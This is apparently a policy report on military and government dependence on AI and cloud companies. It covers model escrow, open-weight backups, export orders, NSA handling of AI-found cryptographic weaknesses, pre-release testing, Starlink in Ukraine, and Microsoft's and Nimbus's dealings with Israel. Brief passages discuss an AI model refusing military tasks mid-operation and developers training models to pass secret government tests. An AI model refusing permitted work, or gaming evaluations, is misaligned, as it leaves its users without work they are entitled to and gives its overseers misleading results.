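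Such a right is probably the best value of the remedies. The supplier would still receive its fee and keep control of its newer models. It might object to supporting uses it had come to regard as wrong, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on the rules for those months.

Storing a model's weights with an independent company would protect the Pentagon for longer. Buyers of important software sometimes ask the seller to deposit its source code this way, and the company releases the code if the seller goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. An AI developer could accept similar terms, but it would worry about theft, because anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without paying for its development. It would also be unlikely to agree to release them over a dispute about how the model is used, which is the case the Pentagon cares about most.

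The stored model would soon be outdated. Michael said in September that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". The Pentagon would also have to find and fix faults without the people who trained the model. Stored weights would not have helped in 2026, when the Pentagon had decided that it did not trust Claude and wanted to stop using it.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model would free the Pentagon from a developer's restrictions and updates, but the Pentagon would need its own chips and staff to run it. It would also still depend on the developer for better models, and the developer could stop giving them away if doing so no longer suited its business.

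Nvidia has a fairly durable reason to keep releasing free models like Nemotron, since they encourage customers to buy its chips. That makes Nemotron a sensible backup for the Pentagon, but using it also increases the Pentagon's reliance on the company that designs most of the chips it already uses.

The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading closed ones. Running one on an isolated network would stop it from sending secrets abroad, but would not reveal whether the developer had trained it to give bad advice in particular circumstances. American officials would also have much less chance of questioning a Chinese developer than an American one.

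On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Such a ban would probably have little effect on the Pentagon's classified networks but a considerable effect on contractors, some of which may use Chinese models indirectly through programming tools. The chairs also want the United States to build up American open models, which would help the Pentagon more than the ban would.

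### Models that the government trains

The government could avoid depending on a developer by training its own models. This is barely realistic for frontier models, because the government would have to match the leading companies' spending on computers and researchers with every new generation. The Pentagon's recent move from Air Force models towards the commercial chatbots on GenAI.mil also counts against the idea.

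Smaller models are a more promising use of public money. A model that recognises radar signals or picks out vehicles in drone video does not need broad language skills, and the military holds the best data for training it. The government could also take an American open-weight model and train it further on secret documents. With either approach, the military would still depend on commercial firms for its most demanding language work, but not for every AI task.

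Government-owned data centres, such as those in the AI Arsenal proposal, would make the Pentagon less dependent on cloud companies but no less dependent on AI developers.

### Ownership stakes and nationalisation

The US government has become a shareholder in several companies it considers important to national security. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare-earth metals, and became its largest shareholder. In August the government took a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat.

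A similar stake in an AI developer would be far more expensive. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion before its shares began trading, so 10% would have cost $96.5 billion, nearly half the Pentagon's research, development and testing budget for 2026. The stake would give the government votes and perhaps better information, but it could not tell managers what to put in a contract. The government would also profit when its own departments bought from the company, which might make officials less willing to switch to a competitor.

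A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions and need not cost any money. The U.S. government obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and can use it to block the closure of some plants. A golden share in an AI company might prevent a sale to foreign owners or a sudden end to military supply. It would not fix a failing model, and the government would need to offer something in exchange for it, such as approval of a merger.

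On 3 March, Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said that companies that claim AI will take white-collar jobs and that also "screw the military" could bring about "the nationalization of our technology". Karp did not name Anthropic, Reuters reported.

Nationalising a company would end its power to refuse the government, but the president would need authority from Congress, as the Supreme Court held in the steel case. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners fair compensation. Buying Anthropic outright at its $965 billion valuation would cost more than four times the Pentagon's annual research, development and testing budget, and it would not bring the company's chip supply under public control.

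In December 1917 President Wilson used a wartime law to take control of most US railways, and the government ran them until March 1920, paying the owners a sum based on their past earnings. Taking over an AI company would not secure its researchers in the way that taking over the railways secured tracks and locomotives. Researchers can resign, and some of those at Anthropic joined it because of its position on safety. If enough of them left, the government would own a model that it could run indefinitely but might be unable to improve.

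## Military capabilities that companies develop first

Second suppliers and stored weights protect the Pentagon from losing a model it already uses, but they do not help if a company discovers something of great military importance and officials do not know about it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects bank payments, private messages and other internet traffic. As far as the public record shows, the government learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them.

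Governments used to lead this field. In the early 1970s mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Researchers at Stanford published the same idea in 1976, but GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997. Whoever makes a discovery first can decide when to disclose it, as two companies could in 2026.

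### The cryptography findings

The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American military and classified networks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the scramble to private talks that began in the summer. At least three companies told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI-testing office, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had more to report than Google. None had broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

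The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. The NSA also wanted to confine any further research to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). It is unclear whether every company complied.

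*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing such accounts. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The NSA could truthfully deny slowing AI even if it had made the request, because cryptography is a small part of what the companies do.

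The public warnings were confusing. On 30 November Anthropic published unrelated research on newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days later the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to such codes. It said unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Many people missed the distinction between a significant threat and an immediate one. Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

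Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December to calm these fears. The companies wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect the government's new standards, they wrote, and both companies would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

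Without the dates, outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported. They also cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards. This secrecy makes sense while people still rely on those standards, but the public must take the word of two companies and an intelligence agency.

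No federal law clearly required either company to report. Both had good reasons to do so, since they depend on the same encryption as everyone else and need the government's goodwill. A company might have acted differently if it were struggling and had a valuable discovery, or if its managers suspected that an agency that reads foreign messages would rather exploit a weakness than fix it.

### Whether to slow the research

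Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that companies should be careful about what they disclose and when, but distinguishes this from holding back discovery. People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. No one can assume, either, that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many academic cryptographers without such a financial interest have long held similar views.

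The case against a long halt is strong. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, which suggests that another company with a similar model could find them too. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to replace old codes in their most important systems and until 2035 in the rest, so a pause of a few months would cover only a fraction of the transition.

Goldwasser's argument is weaker as a response to the fear of theft. A foreign agency that steals an attack developed by an American company may get it sooner than it would have through its own research. Confining the work to a small team reduces that risk without stopping the research, and is easier to defend than a pause. It would also give the NSA early access to results that could help it read other countries' messages.

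The NSA has kept a company's discovery secret before. In 1974, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard found a powerful new method of attack. They made the standard resistant to it and, at the agency's request, kept the method secret. Academics found the method independently and published it in about 1990. Few people in the 1970s had the skill or the computers to repeat IBM's work, but secrecy is unlikely to last sixteen years when several companies own models that can do this kind of mathematics.

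### Models that find software flaws

Companies had already faced a similar choice over models that can break into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of the danger to cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote in later research on cryptography that the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. A software company can use such a model to fix flaws in its products before criminals exploit them, but criminals with the model could find the flaws first.

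OpenAI tried to restrict certain abilities rather than a whole model. On 1 September it said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would get Astra's strongest cyber capabilities at first. This approach lets ordinary customers use the model sooner, but safety then depends on filters and refusals that determined users will try to get around.

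These models also affect which software flaws intelligence agencies can keep secret. When the NSA finds a flaw, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying. Keeping it secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before it warned the company. In 2017, after someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. If a company's model finds a flaw first, the company can tell the software's maker directly, and officials may never get to decide. Early access to the model at least lets an agency learn which flaws other people are likely to find soon.

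The NSA is the only defence agency publicly known to have used Anthropic's Mythos model after the Pentagon banned the company's products. It still had permission to experiment with the model in August. It is unclear whether the NSA had an exemption from the ban, or which other agencies, if any, had access.

The NSA's use of Mythos could be consistent with the Pentagon's complaint that Claude might refuse a task. If Mythos refuses to examine a program, an analyst loses some time, whereas a refusal during an air attack could get people killed. But the NSA's work suggests that the Pentagon could have limited Anthropic's models to certain jobs instead of excluding them all.

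### Older controls on private discoveries

Nuclear secrecy is the strictest precedent for state control of private discoveries. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which dates from 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists unless the government declassifies it. This applies even if a private citizen works it out without government help. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published much of the same information.

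The act would apply to a trained model only in a narrow case. If a model worked out a weapon design from published physics, its answer would probably be secret under the act, and the government might argue that the model's weights were too. No court has considered the question. A developer cannot easily test alone whether its model can do this, because it does not know which facts are secret. Anthropic therefore depends on the government for this testing, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Claude on a top-secret system since 2024.

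The act does not cover cryptography or ordinary software flaws. Congress could extend the same rules to both, but far more people would have to follow them. Few civilians need to know how to build a bomb, while banks, phone makers and universities all have to study how encryption and software fail.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies have a secrecy order placed on a patent application if publishing it might harm national security. Around 6,000 orders are in force, some of them on inventions that received no public money. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device, which the government withdrew after protests. The law would rarely affect a frontier model, because an order requires a patent application and developers usually protect their weights as trade secrets. A company that feared an order could avoid it by not applying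 for a patent.

Ordinary classification rules cover information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. They normally do not cover a company's independent research, but they might cover research by a small team working with the NSA, especially if the agency contributed its own secrets. The arrangement the NSA reportedly wanted could therefore have brought some private research under secrecy rules without a new law.

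The NSA's dispute with academic cryptographers in the late 1970s is closer to what happened in 2026. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned a professional society that publishing cryptography papers might break arms export laws. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented two students' papers at a conference that autumn because the university's lawyers worried about the students' legal position. Bobby Inman, the agency's director, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the arrangement eventually faded.

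Voluntary review could work for a company's written findings. AI companies may accept it more readily than professors did, because a professor's career depends on publishing, while a company often prefers to keep its methods private. But when a model produced the findings, anyone with access to it might get it to repeat the work, so the company has to restrict the model or its answers as well as withhold the paper.

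Export controls are the only older tool that the government is known to have used on a trained model. In a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline, cutting off its American customers too, to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department later allowed release to specific trusted partners and ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

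The episode showed how quickly officials could take a model off the market. Commerce did not have to write a general rule or persuade a judge first, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. Anthropic might have challenged the order as a restriction on speech, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That argument would be harder to win for a model's weights, because people can read source code but can't make sense of billions of numbers. Export orders are also limited as a way of controlling discoveries, because officials have to know about a model before they can restrict it.

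### How officials learn what unreleased models can do

In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the government on the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, leaving mainly voluntary arrangements at federal level. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the office now called CAISI test major models before and after release.

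Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April revived official interest. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) links the announcement to the order Trump signed on 2 June. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed several departments, with the NSA acting for the Pentagon, to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

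The order lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Thirty days may be enough to find the most obvious dangers, but it is a short time to understand a capability that even the developer did not expect.

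Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials worked out the details over the next two months and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House presented the framework to those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration would not publish it or say which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

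The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what the government fears most. Hiding the basic rules is much harder to justify, because smaller companies cannot tell whether their models are covered and Congress cannot easily judge whether the system works. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

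The framework also leaves out open-weight models, according to people who described it to Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The omission is strange because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The administration may want to spare American developers of open models a delay that their Chinese competitors do not face.

Tying the 30 days to release leaves an even larger gap. OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic weaknesses with models they had not released, and a company can use such a model for its own research for months. If the company never plans to sell the model, a test before release may never happen. The government would still depend on the company to report what it found.

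Supervision may be tighter than the public rules suggest. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likened this to "a secret regulatory regime" but gave no names or dates, so readers cannot tell how often companies had refused to change course or what would have happened if they had. After the June export order, developers had good reason to treat government requests as more than advice.

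On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public agreement with Trump, whose preferred name for AI in general is "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls and independent audits, but the commitments are only "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor inside a company could notice a discovery that managers had not reported, but whether the government heard about it would depend on the auditor's contract.

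In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that Congress require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block training it considered too dangerous, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Of these measures, resident evaluators would most reduce the government's dependence on voluntary reports, because they could see what a model was doing long before anyone planned to release it.

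David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture a year earlier, made the same charge against this plan, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). He has a point about expertise, since few people outside the leading companies know how to test a frontier model. Those companies would probably help write the tests and supply many of the testers. Anthropic could also afford the extra staff more easily than a new competitor.

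But Amodei's rules would apply to frontier developers, which already spend billions of dollars on each generation of models, and a compulsory wait would hurt the leading companies most. The charge applies at least as strongly to the administration's own framework. Three large developers commented on a draft that their smaller competitors and the public could not read, whereas anyone could read and criticise a bill in Congress.

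Officials could also use a power to block training to threaten companies over their public statements. A federal judge has already found that the government used a security law to punish Anthropic for such statements, and blocking the company's next training run would be a much stronger threat. Congress could require written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge, but the evidence would often be secret, and the judge might have to rely on the NSA to explain it.

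## Countries that rely on foreign companies, and China's control of its own

American officials could put heavy pressure on Anthropic in 2026 because it is an American company. Britain could not have forced a priority order on it, and losing British contracts would have hurt it much less than losing American ones. Defence ministries have few ways to make a foreign company supply them, though they can refuse to buy from it.

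A foreign customer may lose a service because the company decides to stop it or because the company's home government orders it to. The customer can sue if the company has a local subsidiary or has accepted local law in the contract. But a British or German court cannot cancel a US government order, and damages awarded two years later would not help an army that lost a vital service during a battle.

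### When Washington stops the service

In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter that came with the order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Foreign customers had no warning and nothing specific to argue against. Constantin (2026) recalled in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Indian developers lost the models overnight.

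American customers regained access to Mythos first, though reports differ on which ones. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it the week before lifting the order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, described these first customers as a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

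The suspension lasted less than three weeks and left Anthropic's older models running, so most customers could manage. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments to the government. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". A European ministry that uses these models now depends partly on promises between Anthropic and the US government, and it has no say in them.

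In his memorandum of 5 June, President Trump tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a model on which American forces depend. The memorandum does not extend this protection to allied forces that use the same model. The European Union's AI Act does not protect them either because, as Constantin points out, it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. European armed forces therefore have to secure any protection through their contracts.

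The US government had already cut off Ukraine's access to a commercial service. In March 2025, after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled on television, the United States paused its intelligence support for Ukraine. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government service that distributes satellite images taken by Maxar, an American company, which had not requested the suspension. Ukraine regained access within days, after the two governments reconciled.

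### Starlink in Ukraine

The clearest wartime case of a company restricting a foreign army is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Starlink is not AI, but Ukraine depended on it much as an army might depend on a model hosted in a company's cloud, because every message sent over Starlink passed through a network that SpaceX controlled.

SpaceX sent Ukraine the first Starlink terminals soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. A cyberattack that Western officials blame on Russia had disrupted another satellite operator, and Ukraine had no time to seek competing bids or negotiate detailed terms. By April 2025 it had received more than 50,000 terminals, some from SpaceX and others from donors such as Poland, the United States and Germany.

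The most serious reported incident happened in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the south. Reuters investigated it three years later, and The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reports its findings. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had instructed a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk. Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One person dated the order to 30 September, and the other two remembered only the approximate date.

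Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. The outage may have given some Russian troops time to escape, but it did not stop Ukraine from later recapturing Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

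SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error. A few months earlier, Musk had written on X, "We would never do such a thing." Everyone who described the order spoke anonymously, but Reuters had separate sources for events at SpaceX and at the front, and their accounts were consistent. Musk's motive is less certain. The three people believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack, a fear that some senior American officials shared.

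There is no sign that Washington ordered the shutdown. Ukrainian officials rang the Pentagon in a panic to ask what had happened and got few answers. The US government had helped to arrange Ukraine's Starlink service but apparently could not explain why part of it had stopped.

Accounts conflict about another incident that September, in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in a 2023 biography that Musk had ordered engineers to disable coverage there because he thought a planned Ukrainian attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol could lead to nuclear retaliation. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had turned down a Ukrainian request to switch it on for the attack. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. Musk has also said that American sanctions on Crimea meant he would have needed the US government's permission to activate it there.

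If Musk's version is right, SpaceX refused to extend its service to Crimea but did not withdraw any coverage Ukraine already had there. Such a refusal is easier to defend than cutting off soldiers in battle, since commanders can plan around coverage they know they do not have. But even in this version, the head of a foreign company made a decision that affected whether a naval attack could succeed.

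In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent some uses, including drone attacks. She did not say what the steps were, and a customer cannot easily plan around limits that the supplier won't describe.

Ukraine's arrangement became more formal as governments began to pay for it. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon it could not keep funding the service, which it estimated would cost nearly $400 million over the next year, CNN reported. Musk withdrew the funding request in October, and in 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract. Poland has said it pays about $50 million a year.

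These payments made it harder for SpaceX to stop the service on impulse, but they also gave the paying governments more influence over it. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. Musk denied the report. Ukraine had few alternatives to Starlink. That April it had fewer than 1,000 terminals connected to Eutelsat, a European competitor whose service Germany was funding.

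If a ministry uses a frontier model over the internet, the company that provides it can cut off access, just as SpaceX could with Starlink. A model on the ministry's own isolated network would keep running.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dispute with Israel began on 6 August 2025, when The Guardian revealed that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Guardian worked on the story with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The project followed a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander. According to Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, officers could play back and analyse the calls of an entire population. A data centre in the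 Netherlands held as much as 8,000 terabytes of these calls.

*Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) gives a figure of 11,500 terabytes for July, but that covers Israeli military data in general. Unit 8200 had reportedly turned to Microsoft because it lacked the equipment to store so many calls itself. Azure let it store them without first building a data centre.

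An earlier review by Microsoft had found no breach of its rules, and in May 2025 the company said it believed it had kept its human-rights commitments. It ordered a second inquiry after the Guardian article. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the article and had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the defence ministry. These included some cloud storage and AI services. He pointed to Microsoft's standard terms of service, which forbid the mass surveillance of civilians.

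Investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, messages and internal documents, which showed how much storage in the Netherlands the ministry was using and that it used AI services. They did not look at the stored calls, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their content. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

The shutdown probably did the surveillance programme little harm. Unit 8200 appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the article and about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. According to Berger, Israeli military officials told local news outlets that they had expected the decision, backed up the data and suffered no operational damage. The officials had an interest in playing down the loss,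 but the timing of the move supports their account.

Microsoft also remained a large supplier to the ministry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, lists software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services such as translation among the products the company still provides. Access Now, a digital-rights group, and other organisations complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how extensive the suspension was.

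Employees and investors had been pressing Microsoft to act, and a staff campaign called No Azure for Apartheid wanted it to end all its work for the Israeli military. Protests alone had not led Microsoft to suspend service. The article gave the company evidence of a specific breach, which it could punish without giving up its other work for the military.

Microsoft managers feared that some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew of Unit 8200's work, according to Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*. Some staff felt torn between their duties to the company and their support for the military after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Several of those who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists.

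Microsoft has since promised to review how it manages security clearances in certain countries. Employees with a foreign clearance, like the cleared engineers who work with the Pentagon, may be unable to tell headquarters what they see. This secrecy gives the customer some protection, because a local workforce with local clearances makes a foreign company slower to find out about a breach and perhaps less willing to act on it.

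Berger predicts that security agencies will avoid foreign suppliers if companies often cut them off. Israel had already tried to prevent such cutoffs by negotiating a contract that forbade them.

### The Nimbus contract

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including the armed forces. The contract runs for seven years, and Israel can extend it. Its terms are secret, but The Guardian obtained Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. +972 Magazine described the documents in an article that The Wire republished.

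According to those documents, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service or they later change their policies. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any of the services, provided it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Officials wanted protection in case employees, shareholders or foreign courts pressed the companies to withdraw.

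The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause of 2026 resembles these terms, but Israel got them five years earlier, from foreign companies, and while offering much less money than the American government can. It succeeded because several large companies wanted the contract. Microsoft reportedly lost partly because Google and Amazon were willing to accept the terms, so a medium-sized country can apparently get strong terms if it asks for them while bidders are still competing.

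Israeli officials also worried about foreign governments. An American court can order an American cloud company to hand over a customer's data, even from a server abroad, and forbid the company to tell the customer. The documents describe a secret signal in which the company must pay Israel within 24 hours of handing over data, with the sum based on the telephone code of the country that received them. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 for Italy, whose code is 39. If even identifying the country would reveal too much, the company must pay 100,000 shekels.

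Former American prosecutors told The Guardian that such a signal might break the law. The Israeli officials themselves noted that their demands "might collide" with American law and leave the companies to choose which obligation to break. Amazon denied having any process for getting around its confidentiality duty. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and the finance ministry denied that it makes companies break the law. It is unclear whether either company has ever sent the signal.

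Nimbus protects Israel well against the companies but much less against the US government. If the Commerce Department ordered Google to stop supplying an AI service to the Israeli army, Google would almost certainly obey and dispute the penalty afterwards. Israel could perhaps seize the large data centres that Google and Amazon have built there under the project and keep the machines running for a time, but it would not receive new models or security updates.

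The promise not to suspend also removes a safeguard for other people. When Microsoft found that Unit 8200 had broken its terms, it could withdraw its services. Under the reported terms, Amazon would have to keep storing the same calls or pay the penalties. Amazon told The Guardian that it has no "visibility" into its customers' workloads, so it might not know it was storing the calls.

### NATO buys Maven

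On 25 March 2025 NATO completed its purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for all the alliance's operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that staff would begin using it within 30 days and that NATO did not disclose the price. At the time, the Trump administration was arguing with European governments about tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance.

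NATO bought Maven without a competition. A representative of its military headquarters told Janes that the process took only six months, one of the quickest in the alliance's history, and that nine NATO nations had already used the system. Their experience with it was a sensible reason to choose it, because commanders wanted something that worked at once and could exchange data with American forces. But by skipping a competition, NATO gave up its best chance to bargain over terms. Israel had used a similar chance well.

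NATO had installed the system at its supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a command in the Netherlands by the time Vice Admiral Morley spoke about it. According to Janes, Morley said the alliance was only "at the foothills" of understanding what the system could do, and urged care over "pouring data in and pulling data out".

NATO is an unusual foreign customer, because the United States is a member and an American general commands its operations. The US government would have little need to switch off Maven to stop a NATO operation. European members face a greater risk if they have to act without American help, because their staff would have trained for years on software that an American company maintains.

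Allies could reduce this risk by agreeing on common formats and rules instead of buying the same product. Wei and Shu argue that allied forces do not need identical models, as long as their systems can exchange records of where information came from, what limits apply to it and who authorised an action. A French headquarters could then use a French model and still pass its results to an American headquarters. NATO would first have to agree on those standards, which would probably take far longer than six months.

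### What Britain, France and Germany keep at home

European governments talk a lot about "sovereign" AI, but they often mean only that the data stay inside their borders. Wei and Shu set a more demanding standard, saying that a state should control which AI outputs may inform which actions, how the system assigns tasks to models, when it changes versions, what limits it applies, what records it keeps, and who gives final approval. Storing data in Britain or Germany does not by itself give either government control over any of these.

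| Arrangement | Date | Sum | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Google Cloud | September 2025 | £400 million | Cloud software and most of the hardware |
| Britain and Palantir | End of 2025 | £240.6 million over three years | Software for combining and analysing data |
| France's defence AI agency | May 2024 | About €300 million a year | Makers of its main computer and the chips inside |
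| France and Mistral | December 2025 | Not disclosed | Chips and some of the investors |
| Germany and Google Cloud | May 2025 | Not disclosed | Cloud software and most of the hardware |
| Germany, with Helsing and Stark | February 2026 | About €270 million each at first | Some of the investors and components |

Britain depends most openly on American companies. Its Ministry of Defence paid Palantir £75 million under a three-year agreement signed in 2022. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the ministry and Palantir announced a partnership in which Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and the two would look for work worth up to £750 million over five years. Those figures are ambitions, but at the end of the year the ministry awarded Palantir a three-year contract for £240.6 million. It did so without a competition, and the contract is worth more than three times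 as much as the 2022 agreement.

The Palantir contract has grown, as one would expect when a customer has built its work around one company's software. Palantir's promise of jobs in Britain gives ministers a little influence over the company, but also a reason not to offend it. The Google contract is for an isolated cloud, partly to help Britain share secrets with the United States, and for that purpose American technology is an advantage as well as a risk.

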